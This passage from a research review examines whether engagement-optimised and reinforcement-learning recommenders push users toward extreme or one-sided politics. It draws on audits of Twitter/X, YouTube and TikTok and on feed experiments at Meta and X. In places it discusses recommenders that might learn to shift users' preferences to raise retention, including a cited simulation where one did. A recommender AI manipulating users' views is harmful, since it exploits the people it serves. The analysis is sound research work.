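The horizons are mostly short. In the earlier worked example, a discount factor of 0.9 makes conversion worthwhile only if each item has more than about a 7% chance of changing the user, which would be a remarkable effect for a political video. The system for promoting authors comes closest to a long horizon, because its ten steps can stretch over months and repeated contact with one commentator could plausibly shift a user's views. But it estimates the future of one user's relationship with one author, so it isn't directly rewarded for preparing the user for a different author with similar politics.

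No platform here includes a user's political position in the reward, but a system could still use signs of political preference in records that have no political labels. Watch time and gifts per author would show growing attachment to a partisan streamer, and Pinterest's interest clusters could show a new interest in politics.

Exploration is more limited. The author system can occasionally try a different weight for an author, but it doesn't experiment with planned sequences of political content. Conservative Q-learning lowers its value estimates for actions that rarely appear in the logs, so a recommender trained with it is unlikely to try an unusual strategy. The recommender could still learn from sequences that occurred by accident. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender used a model trained on ordinary records to learn how to shift users' preferences.

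Scale compensates for some of the noise that worried zdgroff. *OneRec Technical Report* treats a 0.01% improvement in Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure as statistically significant. A company can therefore detect when a version of its recommender changes behaviour very slightly, and keep that version. The test measures the total effect but doesn't show which videos produced it or whether anyone's opinions changed.

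### Why a retention reward can cut either way

*KLAN* defines Kuaishou's retention measure as the sum of daily active users over the last seven days, divided by the number of people active at any time in the test. If 100 people took part and 70 opened the app each day, the result is 490/100, or 4.9 days per person.

A platform that wants this number to rise has reasons to treat its users well. People who feel misled or harassed may leave, and the platform then loses all their later visits. Pinterest tries to avoid such losses by penalizing items that users open only briefly, and rates of hiding and reporting posts fell when it introduced the penalty.

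Variety can also help retention. *ConAlign* (2026) tested a Kuaishou recommender designed to recover interests that earlier training had suppressed, and both diversity and retention rose. Pinterest's reward for unfamiliar items slightly increased the share of weekly users who used Pinterest in two or more ways. If these results hold for politics, a retention reward could work against narrowing a feed to one political position.

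But the 4.9 days figure doesn't distinguish between people who returned because the app was useful and people who couldn't stop checking it. Retention counts a user who comes back every morning to be angry at the other party the same as one who comes back for recipes. The celebrity campaign that Luo and colleagues studied urged people to go to sleep but raised late-night use, and a retention reward would count that increase as a success. The higher spending on Kwai is also ambiguous, because viewers may value the streamers they pay or regret the money afterwards.

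An overall improvement can also hide losses among some users. Pinterest's first version of the penalty improved the overall figures on the home feed, but retention and engagement trended down among less regular users in a longer test, so the engineers changed the threshold for that group. On a political platform, a feed could lose moderates and still raise its average retention if partisans came back more often.

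### What outsiders cannot see

The tests at Kuaishou and Pinterest measured time, actions, revenue and return visits. They did not measure political attitudes, or whether people would still have chosen the same videos after a month with a random feed. A rise in watch time could come from better predictions, fewer people leaving or a change in tastes. The papers therefore show that the platforms used reinforcement learning, but provide no evidence on whether they steered their users' preferences.

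The researchers behind the author system varied the discount factor, which is close to the comparison that would help, and found that it had little effect on the results. But they used simulated users and measured only session length and watch time.

Companies also choose which experiments to publish, and most of the detailed examples here come from one company. Outsiders don't have access to the logs needed to follow individual users, or to the tests a company ran and abandoned.

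X keeps private the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the published code less transparent than it first appears, because a trained model now controls the selection. Such a model is harder to interpret than a list of rules. The weights show how much a predicted reply counts, but not why the model expects a particular user to reply to a particular post. Researchers have to compare the feed with another one on real accounts to find out how it affects the mix of political posts.

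## Does ranking by engagement show people more extreme political content?

On Twitter in early 2023, the feed ranked by engagement contained more partisan and more hostile posts than a plain list of the latest posts from the accounts people followed. On YouTube in the same year, the recommendations led to less partisan videos than heavy partisan viewers picked for themselves. These findings are compatible because the researchers compared the platforms' choices with different alternatives. The studies here cover only what people see, so they can't show whether a system amplified a leaning or steered people towards one, or whether anyone's opinions changed.

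### Twitter's ranking against the latest posts

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter with 806 US users from 11 to 27 February 2023, after preregistering their hypotheses. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding them while it collected them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets in one shuffled list.

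Twitter's ranking at about that time relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, none of which was a measure of politics. They included retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Participants placed each political tweet on a scale from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), and the researchers used its distance from zero to measure partisanship, which is extremity in the sense defined earlier. The tweets that the ranking chose were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the author's political opponents was higher by the same amount. Anger was higher by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and by 0.75 among political ones. In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and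 38% in the chronological feed.

The ranking raised the share of political tweets from the other side from 11% to 16%, so it did not confine users to their own side. The share from a user's own side barely changed, from 48% to 50%, and the share of moderate tweets fell.

Earlier research had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but people may simply follow emotional accounts. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological feed of posts from accounts that users chose to follow largely solves this problem. People might still want the angrier posts from those accounts and have no way to ask for them, so Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Twitter's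 own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, even though participants in this study liked its political tweets less.

The language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets and produced a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the result depends on how participants judged them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users.

### Ranking by what users say they want

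The researchers then used these answers to build a third feed for each person. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

The feed ranked by users' stated preferences was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. For example, a Democrat would no longer see Republican attacks on Democrats but would still see Democratic attacks on Republicans. Ranking by stated preference may therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold.

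The test ranked only twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so it could not show what a platform would achieve with millions of posts to choose from. People might welcome civil posts from the other side, but the twenty tweets may have included few of them. A variant that broke ties by putting the less hostile tweet first greatly reduced the amplification of hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Ties are common with only three possible scores, so the rule for breaking them can change much of the feed.

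### Replies to infuriating posts

Engagement and stated preference may diverge partly because people reply to posts they dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 X users in the United States in September and October 2024. They compared each user's priorities among 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security, with the values expressed in posts, which a language model labelled. They then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed.

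They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed and 0 if they are unrelated. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The table gives the average correlation between users' values and the values in other sets of posts.

| Posts compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
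|---|---|---|
| Posts that the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they replied to posts that had little to do with those values or slightly conflicted with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but the code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

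A post that draws angry replies can therefore outrank one that draws likes. Each reply can also push similar posts higher. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27, an infuriating post with a 1% chance of getting each scores 0.28. If the user replies to a few such posts and the system raises its estimated chance of a reply to 2%, the next one scores 0.55. Epstein and colleagues propose that this loop explains why the algorithm promotes posts that conflict with users' values.

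They suggest that the loop is stronger for Democrats because the posts with the most engagement across X express values closer to those of Republicans, so Democrats see more posts to argue with. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said that X might carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats might more often engage with posts they disagree with. He said he would need more research to find out.

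The way the study calculates the correlation may also partly explain the gap between the parties. The algorithm promoted posts about tradition, rule-following and societal security, and demoted posts about caring. The paper describes a single promotion estimate for each value. If the same estimates apply to every user, some of the gap may arise because Republicans rank the promoted values higher, without any feedback loop driven by each user's replies.

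There is little evidence for the loop itself. The records of personal engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, which implies about 65 replies. The study was observational, and nobody tested whether replying to a post changed what the user saw next. A replication found the same gap between the parties, with correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The study also doesn't measure extremity, since a mild post about tradition can conflict with a user's values as much as a furious one.

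X may have weakened the loop since then. According to 404 Media, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger). He said that X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The article contains no data to support this. The weights X published in August 2026 still counted a reply ten times as much as a like.

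### Extreme, congenial or conservative

A feed can move closer to its user's views without becoming more extreme. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, measured how the ranking changed the visibility of accounts that participants followed. For 51 far-left participants, it raised the visibility of far-left accounts by 21.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 43%. For 92 participants on the left and centre-left, it also favoured accounts close to their own position. A ranking that simply favoured extreme accounts would have shown this second group more from accounts further to the left. Twitter's ranking showed them about 10% less, although the interval for that estimate includes zero.

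*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter made visible, reviews an audit by Bandy and Diakopoulos that used automated accounts to imitate users from different communities. Twitter's algorithmic feed showed these accounts more niche partisan sources and fewer bipartisan ones.

A third possibility is that ranking favours one party. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 100 posts that users saw under X's algorithmic and chronological settings in the summer of 2023, with data from 784 people at the start of the experiment and 599 at the end. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. This tilt predates Elon Musk's ownership of the platform. Research by Huszár and colleagues, published in 2022 and cited in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*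 (2026), found that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning political content. However, conservative posts aren't necessarily extreme, and a feed could move to the right while dropping posts from both extremes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that only a small proportion of the content Facebook users saw was explicitly about politics or news. Most of what they saw came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, but relatively few users had extremely high exposure to such sources.

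### YouTube compared with its own viewers

Early audits of YouTube looked for paths that led viewers to extreme channels. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* recounts that in 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues traced recommendations from pseudo-intellectual videos to the alt-right, a far-right movement. Other auditors had bots or people choose videos by a fixed rule, and found that the recommendations were ideologically biased. But studies that recorded what real people watched over many months found that, on average, viewers did not watch more radical content over time or as a session got longer.

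In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined records of real viewing with rule-following bots because, they argue, neither method alone shows what YouTube causes. The records don't include the recommendations that people ignored, and the bots don't show what a person would have chosen instead.

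The study used 125 viewing histories of real people in the United States, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022 and chosen to range from centrist to heavily far-right. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from it, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three watched videos that YouTube recommended. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar video, and one took a random video from the homepage.

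The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person's choices. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. On a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, the baseline gap ranged from 0.016 for a random sidebar video to 0.047 for the homepage. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would add 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation. The gap stayed about the same as the bots watched more videos, which is evidence against the recommendations becoming steadily more extreme. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

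The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's interests change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to videos from a centrist history. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of a viewer with no far-right history. The homepage also became neutral on average in that time, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 centrist videos. A far-right history of 120 videos slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

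An important limit of the experiment is that the real person may have found some of those far-right channels through earlier YouTube recommendations. The comparison shows what would happen if he let YouTube choose from now on, but not what he would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. The experiment also covered only desktop viewing, and it scored whole channels, so an extreme video on a moderate channel would count as moderate.

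### How bots without preferences can mislead

Suppose that far-right videos make up 60% of what a viewer picks for himself, 40% of what the sidebar offers him, and 5% of what an unpersonalized feed would offer. The sidebar then promotes far-right videos eightfold relative to the unpersonalized feed, but it is moderating relative to his own choices. A bot that clicks on whatever comes first measures only the 40%, and an auditor who has no figure to compare it with may take it as proof that the recommender is responsible.

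Bots can also have viewing habits that few real people share. Only about 1% of the viewing histories in the YouTube sample fell into the mostly far-right group, so we can learn little about ordinary viewers from an audit in which a bot watches only far-right channels.

On platforms where users follow accounts, the result depends on which accounts a bot follows first. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, researchers released bots with no political preferences on Twitter and tracked them. Bots that first followed right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side. Those that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre and began to spread more conservative content.

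Researchers can let the platform choose whom their test accounts follow, rather than choosing themselves. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) audited Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections and had half of its automated accounts follow whoever Twitter suggested, as new users might. This is more realistic, but it means that Twitter's recommendations also partly determine what appears in the chronological feed.

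### TikTok, where users choose less

YouTube viewers mostly pick the next video themselves, while TikTok picks it for its users, who can influence later videos only through actions such as liking and sharing. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues call these "direct" and "indirect" agency in an early version of their TikTok study (2025). Users' own choices are therefore a less likely explanation for the partisan content they see on TikTok.

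The published version, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), reports 323 week-long audits between 30 April and 11 November 2024. New accounts, which appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia, first watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party. They then spent six days watching whatever the For You feed played. A comparison group in Georgia skipped the first stage. Language models classified the politics of videos with English transcripts, which were available for 23% of the unique videos recommended.

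Democratic and Republican accounts on TikTok both received more content from their own side than the comparison group did, but the mix differed by party. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts received favourable to theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favourable to the other side than Republican accounts did, mostly attacks on Democrats. The rate of attacks on the account's own party was 14.2% for Democratic accounts and 5.8% for Republican accounts.

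Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models in which recommendations depended only on public counts such as likes, comments, plays and followers. The actual tilt was substantially larger than these models predicted. Engagement could still be the cause, because TikTok also has private data, such as how long people watch. The starting videos may also have contributed. Eight of the twelve Democratic source accounts belonged to officeholders, while the Republican sources were more often independent creators, and TikTok may group users by the kind of account they watch.

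Within each audit, political content jumped after the first stage and then declined, though it stayed above the comparison group's level. If the system led people ever deeper into politics, we would expect political content to keep rising. Over the months before the election, new accounts on both sides received increasingly one-sided feeds, which could reflect the campaign or a change at TikTok. The study classified videos by the party they helped or attacked, not by how extreme they were.

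A smaller audit shows how much the results depend on the bots' behaviour. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching large numbers of partisan election videos did not, by itself, meaningfully personalise the politics of an account's feed. A study that used only passive watching might have concluded that TikTok ignores political leaning.

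### Why the answers differ

The main studies differ most in what they compared the platform's choices with.

| Study | Platform and date of feeds | Comparison | What the platform showed more of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Latest posts from followed accounts | Partisan, angry and hostile posts |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Chronological feed | Conservative posts |
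| Epstein and colleagues | X, autumn 2024 | All posts from followed accounts | Posts at odds with users' values |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | YouTube, early 2023 | The viewer's own later choices | More moderate videos |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | TikTok, April–November 2024 | Accounts trained on the other party | Attacks on Democrats |

The platforms also reward different signals. Twitter's formula counted replies heavily, and someone who is furious about a post can reply in seconds. YouTube rewards watch time, which a furious viewer may reduce by closing a long video. This difference could explain why hostile material from the other side did well on Twitter, but none of these studies tested that by changing the signal on a single platform.

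The date of an audit matters because platforms change their systems. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and claimed that this cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the period since then, and their bots can't show whether the earlier audits were right about the older system.

Researchers also have to decide which user choices to hold fixed. Epstein and colleagues considered only posts from followed accounts, which separates the effect of ranking from users' choices about whom to follow but may leave out much of the feed. In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), two automated accounts followed 64 politicians from eight parties, and only 20% of the posts in their For You feeds came from accounts they followed. The TikTok audit instead fixed the accounts'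 behaviour, so its Democratic accounts kept watching videos that attacked Democrats. A real Democrat might have swiped away and then been shown fewer of them.

The ranking algorithm also influences what people see in a chronological feed. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users who had started following conservative activist accounts through X's algorithmic feed kept following them after switching it off. People who post may also learn to write posts that rank well. Both effects would make the chronological feed more like the ranked one, so comparing the two would understate how much ranking has changed what people see.

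## Do people's political positions move as a result?

Experiments on real users have had mixed results. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months had no detectable effect on political attitudes. On X in 2023, people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became slightly more conservative on current issues within seven weeks, but people who switched the other way did not become less conservative.

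### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Andrew Guess of Princeton University and his colleagues ran the 2020 experiment with researchers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had agreed to take part. From late September to late December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed.

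Facebook users in the chronological-feed group spent about a fifth less time on the platform. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and content from sources on the other political side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

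Despite this, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge. For affective polarisation on Facebook, the estimate was close to zero and its 95% confidence interval extended about 0.03 standard deviations either side, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect by chance.

Some of the changes may have cancelled out. The chronological feed contained more political content, which might harden people's views, but less incivility, which might soften them. Iyer reports that people given the chronological feed also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which both rank what they show, so the experiment did not take people out of ranked feeds altogether.

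The same project tested two narrower changes on Facebook. In one, about 23,000 users spent three months with or without reshared posts in their feeds. Those without reshares saw much less political news, clicked on less partisan news, and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes did not change.

The other experiment tests more directly whether echo chambers polarise people. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* studied 23,377 users. It compared the normal feed with one that ranked lower everything from friends, pages and groups on the user's own side, including posts unrelated to politics. Like-minded content made up 36.2% of the altered feed and 53.7% of the normal one. Most of the replacement came from sources that leaned neither way. None of eight attitude measures, which included ideological extremity and affective polarisation, changed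 detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. Political and news posts each made up only about 7% of a typical user's feed before the experiment, so even a large change to the feed made only a small change to the political content people saw.

### The control feed changed during the study

The Facebook experiment compared a chronological feed with the ranking Meta was using at the time, which was not its ordinary one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the 2020 election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

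In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A considerable part of that difference may therefore come from the emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the periods do not match exactly and that the studies measured untrustworthy content differently.

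Their evidence concerns exposure, so it does not show that attitudes would have changed under ordinary ranking. But if the emergency measures made the ranked feed unusually calm, the experiment may have understated the difference between ordinary ranking and a chronological feed. Facebook also changed the measures during the experiment. *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped write, detailing 12 of the 63 measures. Facebook withdrew one of these on 30 November and others in early December, weeks before the experiment ended.

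Guess and colleagues stand by their methods and results, according to Jackson, and say they had cautioned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

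The dispute later widened to include Meta's role in the research. *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025), by two academics from the project, rejected the charge that the project had given industry partners control over how researchers coded variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objected that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, but they depended on Meta to tell them what the control group was seeing.

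### Turning X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues avoided this dependence by running their experiment without X's involvement, and they tested switching between the ranked and chronological feeds in both directions. In July 2023 they recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. About 76% were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to use it and complete a second survey about seven weeks later.

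Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed. About 85% of all those who finished said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The analysis compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. In the table, P is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if switching had no effect.

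| Outcome | Turning ranking on (95% interval) | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 points (P = 0.40) |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 points (P = 0.45) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 points (P = 0.61) |
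| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 points (P = 0.86) |

The intervals in the middle column are wide, and several come close to zero. The result is firmer for an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. Turning the ranking on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

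Turning the ranking off moved the same index by 0.017 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction. The published P value of 0.453 implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If turning the ranking off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the estimate would have been about −0.12, far outside that interval. A small sample is therefore unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

Turning the ranking on or off did not change partisanship or affective polarisation. On a combined measure of the two, the estimated effects were −0.004 standard deviations for turning it on and 0.002 for turning it off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is more rigid than opinions about current events and less likely to shift in a few weeks.

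### Why switching off might not reverse the effect

The study's explanation is that people start following accounts that the ranked feed shows them and keep following them afterwards. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Those who switched also followed more political activists, and the whole increase was in conservative activists. Turning the ranking off did not significantly change whom people followed.

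The researchers checked whether these choices affected what people would see without the ranking by looking at participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than in those of people who had not. There was no such difference before the experiment.

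The survey averages also fit this account. The share of people who lacked a positive view of Zelensky was 33.4% among those who stayed on the chronological feed, 40.9% among those who switched to the ranked feed, and 41.0% among those who had used the ranked feed all along. Seven weeks seem to have been enough for those who switched to reach about the same level as the long-term users, though the people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the others in age, education and how often they used X.

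These differences are also the main reason for doubt, because the experiment randomised which feed people used during the study but not which one they had used before. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on observed characteristics. But choosing the chronological feed takes deliberate effort, and people who make that effort may respond differently to political content for reasons a survey does not capture, such as a stronger desire for control.

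Another problem is that many people in the chronological group had presumably already used the ranked feed, since it was the default. If it had already led them to follow conservative activists, a second period of exposure should have had less effect. It still had an effect, perhaps because the influence of the earlier exposure had faded or because the ranking promoted different accounts in 2023.

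Gauthier and colleagues say their mechanism might also explain why leaving a platform seems to affect people's politics more than switching off its ranking does, since leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Experiments provide only weak evidence that leaving has this effect. In 2018, Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook for a month and found that an index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations. But the index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, which is partly a measure of exposure. Without that question, the effect roughly halves and is no longer statistically significant. Neither of the two measures of affective polarisation changed significantly. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, people who left Facebook for six weeks reported fewer net votes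 for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Hiding hostile posts for a week

Affective polarisation did change in an experiment that targeted hostile posts directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. After one week, the effect on affective polarisation was about as large as the national change over three years.

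For scale, Boxell and colleagues' index of affective polarisation in the United States rose from about 25 points in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, an average of 0.6 points a year. At that pace, it rises a little under 2 points in three years.

Piccardi and colleagues measured the main outcome the day after the experiment ended, so they can't say how long the effect lasted. A survey so soon after the week of reranking might also have led some participants to guess what the researchers hoped to find. To reduce this risk, they told participants only the essentials about the study's purpose.

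This result seems to conflict with the finding that X's own ranking left affective polarisation unchanged, because Twitter's ranking showed people more hostile posts than a chronological feed did. Milli and colleagues also found that people felt better about their own side and worse about the other after reading tweets the ranking had chosen. These feelings may fade quickly, so that a survey taken straight after a tweet or a week of reranking detects them, but a general survey several weeks into an experiment does not. Another possible explanation is that X's ranked feed also contains more entertainment, which dilutes the effect of the hostile posts, whereas the browser extension changed only the ranking of hostile posts.

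### Weeks of exposure and decades of change

A few weeks is also too short a time to reveal much about a process as slow as the national trend. Boxell and colleagues put the American increase at 1.08 standard deviations over 42 years, or about 0.026 a year. In the Facebook experiment, people answered the relevant questions after about six weeks on average. At the national rate, the increase over six weeks would be about 0.003 standard deviations, a tenth of the experiment's margin of error of 0.03 in either direction.

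Even if Facebook's ranking caused the whole trend, the experiment would have found no effect if turning ranking off only stopped hostility from growing further. It could have detected an effect only if existing hostility had also faded fast enough to undo more than a year of the trend in six weeks. The null result is therefore better evidence about the benefits of a short break from ranking than about what ranking did over the previous decade.

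Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, also say in Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* that they don't know why attitudes did not change. They suggest it may be because the experiment was too short, the platforms had already been around for too long, or people have other sources of information.

On X, by contrast, opinions changed in seven weeks. The questions about Trump and Ukraine were about events in the news at the time, and people may have less settled views on such events. Nobody knows whether the shift would have kept growing, levelled off or faded once those events left the news.

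### One user and a whole network

These experiments all changed the feeds of only a small share of users. If ranking leads people to write angrier posts, those posts also appear in chronological feeds. Suppose this raises the anger in every feed by 4 points, and the ranked feed selects posts that are 1 point angrier still. An experiment that gives a few people a chronological feed would detect only the 1 point. Milli and colleagues identify this as a limit of the Facebook experiment.

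People with a chronological feed on Facebook still saw posts and reshares from friends whose feeds were ranked, so ranking also affected them indirectly. A fair test would give whole communities the same type of feed, so that most of a person's contacts had it too.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates changing the share of users who get a chronological feed, which is hard to do on a real platform. With a chronological feed, users engaged less on average but spread their attention more evenly over the influential accounts they already followed, whereas with algorithmic curation their attention gathered on the accounts that similar users favoured. The model does not allow new connections to form, and its results on attention do not show that opinions would also spread out.

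### A shift in one direction is not polarisation

To tell whether political positions polarised or concentrated, we need to know who moved, because an average shift of 0.12 standard deviations could come from everyone moving equally.

The estimates by party suggest that Republicans and Independents account for most of the shift and that Democrats' views hardly changed, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to test this reliably. If the estimates are right, the gap between the parties on these issues grew, even though the two sides liked each other no less. People who did not identify as Democrats made up 54% of the whole sample. If their share was the same among people who started on the chronological feed, and Democrats did not move at all, the others must have moved by about 0.22 standard deviations (0.12 divided by 0.54) to produce the average shift.

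This differs from the result on the circle of preferences, where a recommender drew simulated users to a distant position that they would not otherwise have approached. A feed would have to move Democrats furthest to gather the whole population in a conservative region. Democrats on X hardly moved, although the ranked feed also showed them a larger share of conservative posts. The questions they were asked may partly explain this. For example, so few Democrats considered the Trump investigations unacceptable that a small change among them would be hard to detect.

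People's positions can also concentrate without changing the average, as in the earlier example where ten users gathered at one point. Researchers could look for this by comparing both the average position under each feed and the variance, which measures how widely positions are scattered. They would need large samples, because variances are harder to estimate precisely than averages.

### Trends that social media does not easily explain

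Much of the growth in American polarisation came before social media. Boxell and colleagues document a rise in affective polarisation that began decades before Facebook existed, and almost all of that rise came from growing dislike of the other party. Twitter did not introduce a ranked feed until 2016.

In earlier research covering the United States from 1996 to 2012, Boxell and colleagues found that polarisation grew fastest in the demographic groups least likely to use the internet and social media. They also compared about a dozen countries and found that affective polarisation rose in some and fell in others, with no clear link to internet access.

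Other media are a competing explanation for polarisation. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that cable news could account for an increase in polarisation about as large as the one in the United States between 2000 and 2008. Changes within the parties, such as the movement of white Southern voters to the Republicans, may also have contributed.

Ranked feeds could still have contributed later. The comparison between demographic groups ends in 2012, and people who never go online can still hear from politicians and journalists who do. The trends are also in hostility between parties, so they don't show whether feeds concentrated people's opinions on particular issues. But they make it unlikely that ranking caused most of the rise in hostility.

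### Why these experiments do not test reinforcement learning

None of the experiments varied how far ahead a recommender optimizes. They compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, or changed how prominently certain kinds of post appeared. X's ranked feed reorders posts, leaves some out and adds others from accounts the user does not follow, and the experiment measured the combined effect of these changes. A recommender that optimizes only for immediate responses could have caused the whole effect, because the posts most likely to get those responses may have been more conservative.

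Comparing two recommenders that differ only in their discount factor, as suggested earlier, would isolate the effect of a longer horizon. To detect political change, researchers would have to run both for months and survey people on the left, right and centre. They would also need people who had not already spent years with a long-horizon system. In the earlier worked example, a converted user stays converted, so switching him to a chronological feed afterwards would change nothing, and researchers would see the same result if the system had never influenced him.

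## Do chatbots trained on user feedback raise the same problem?

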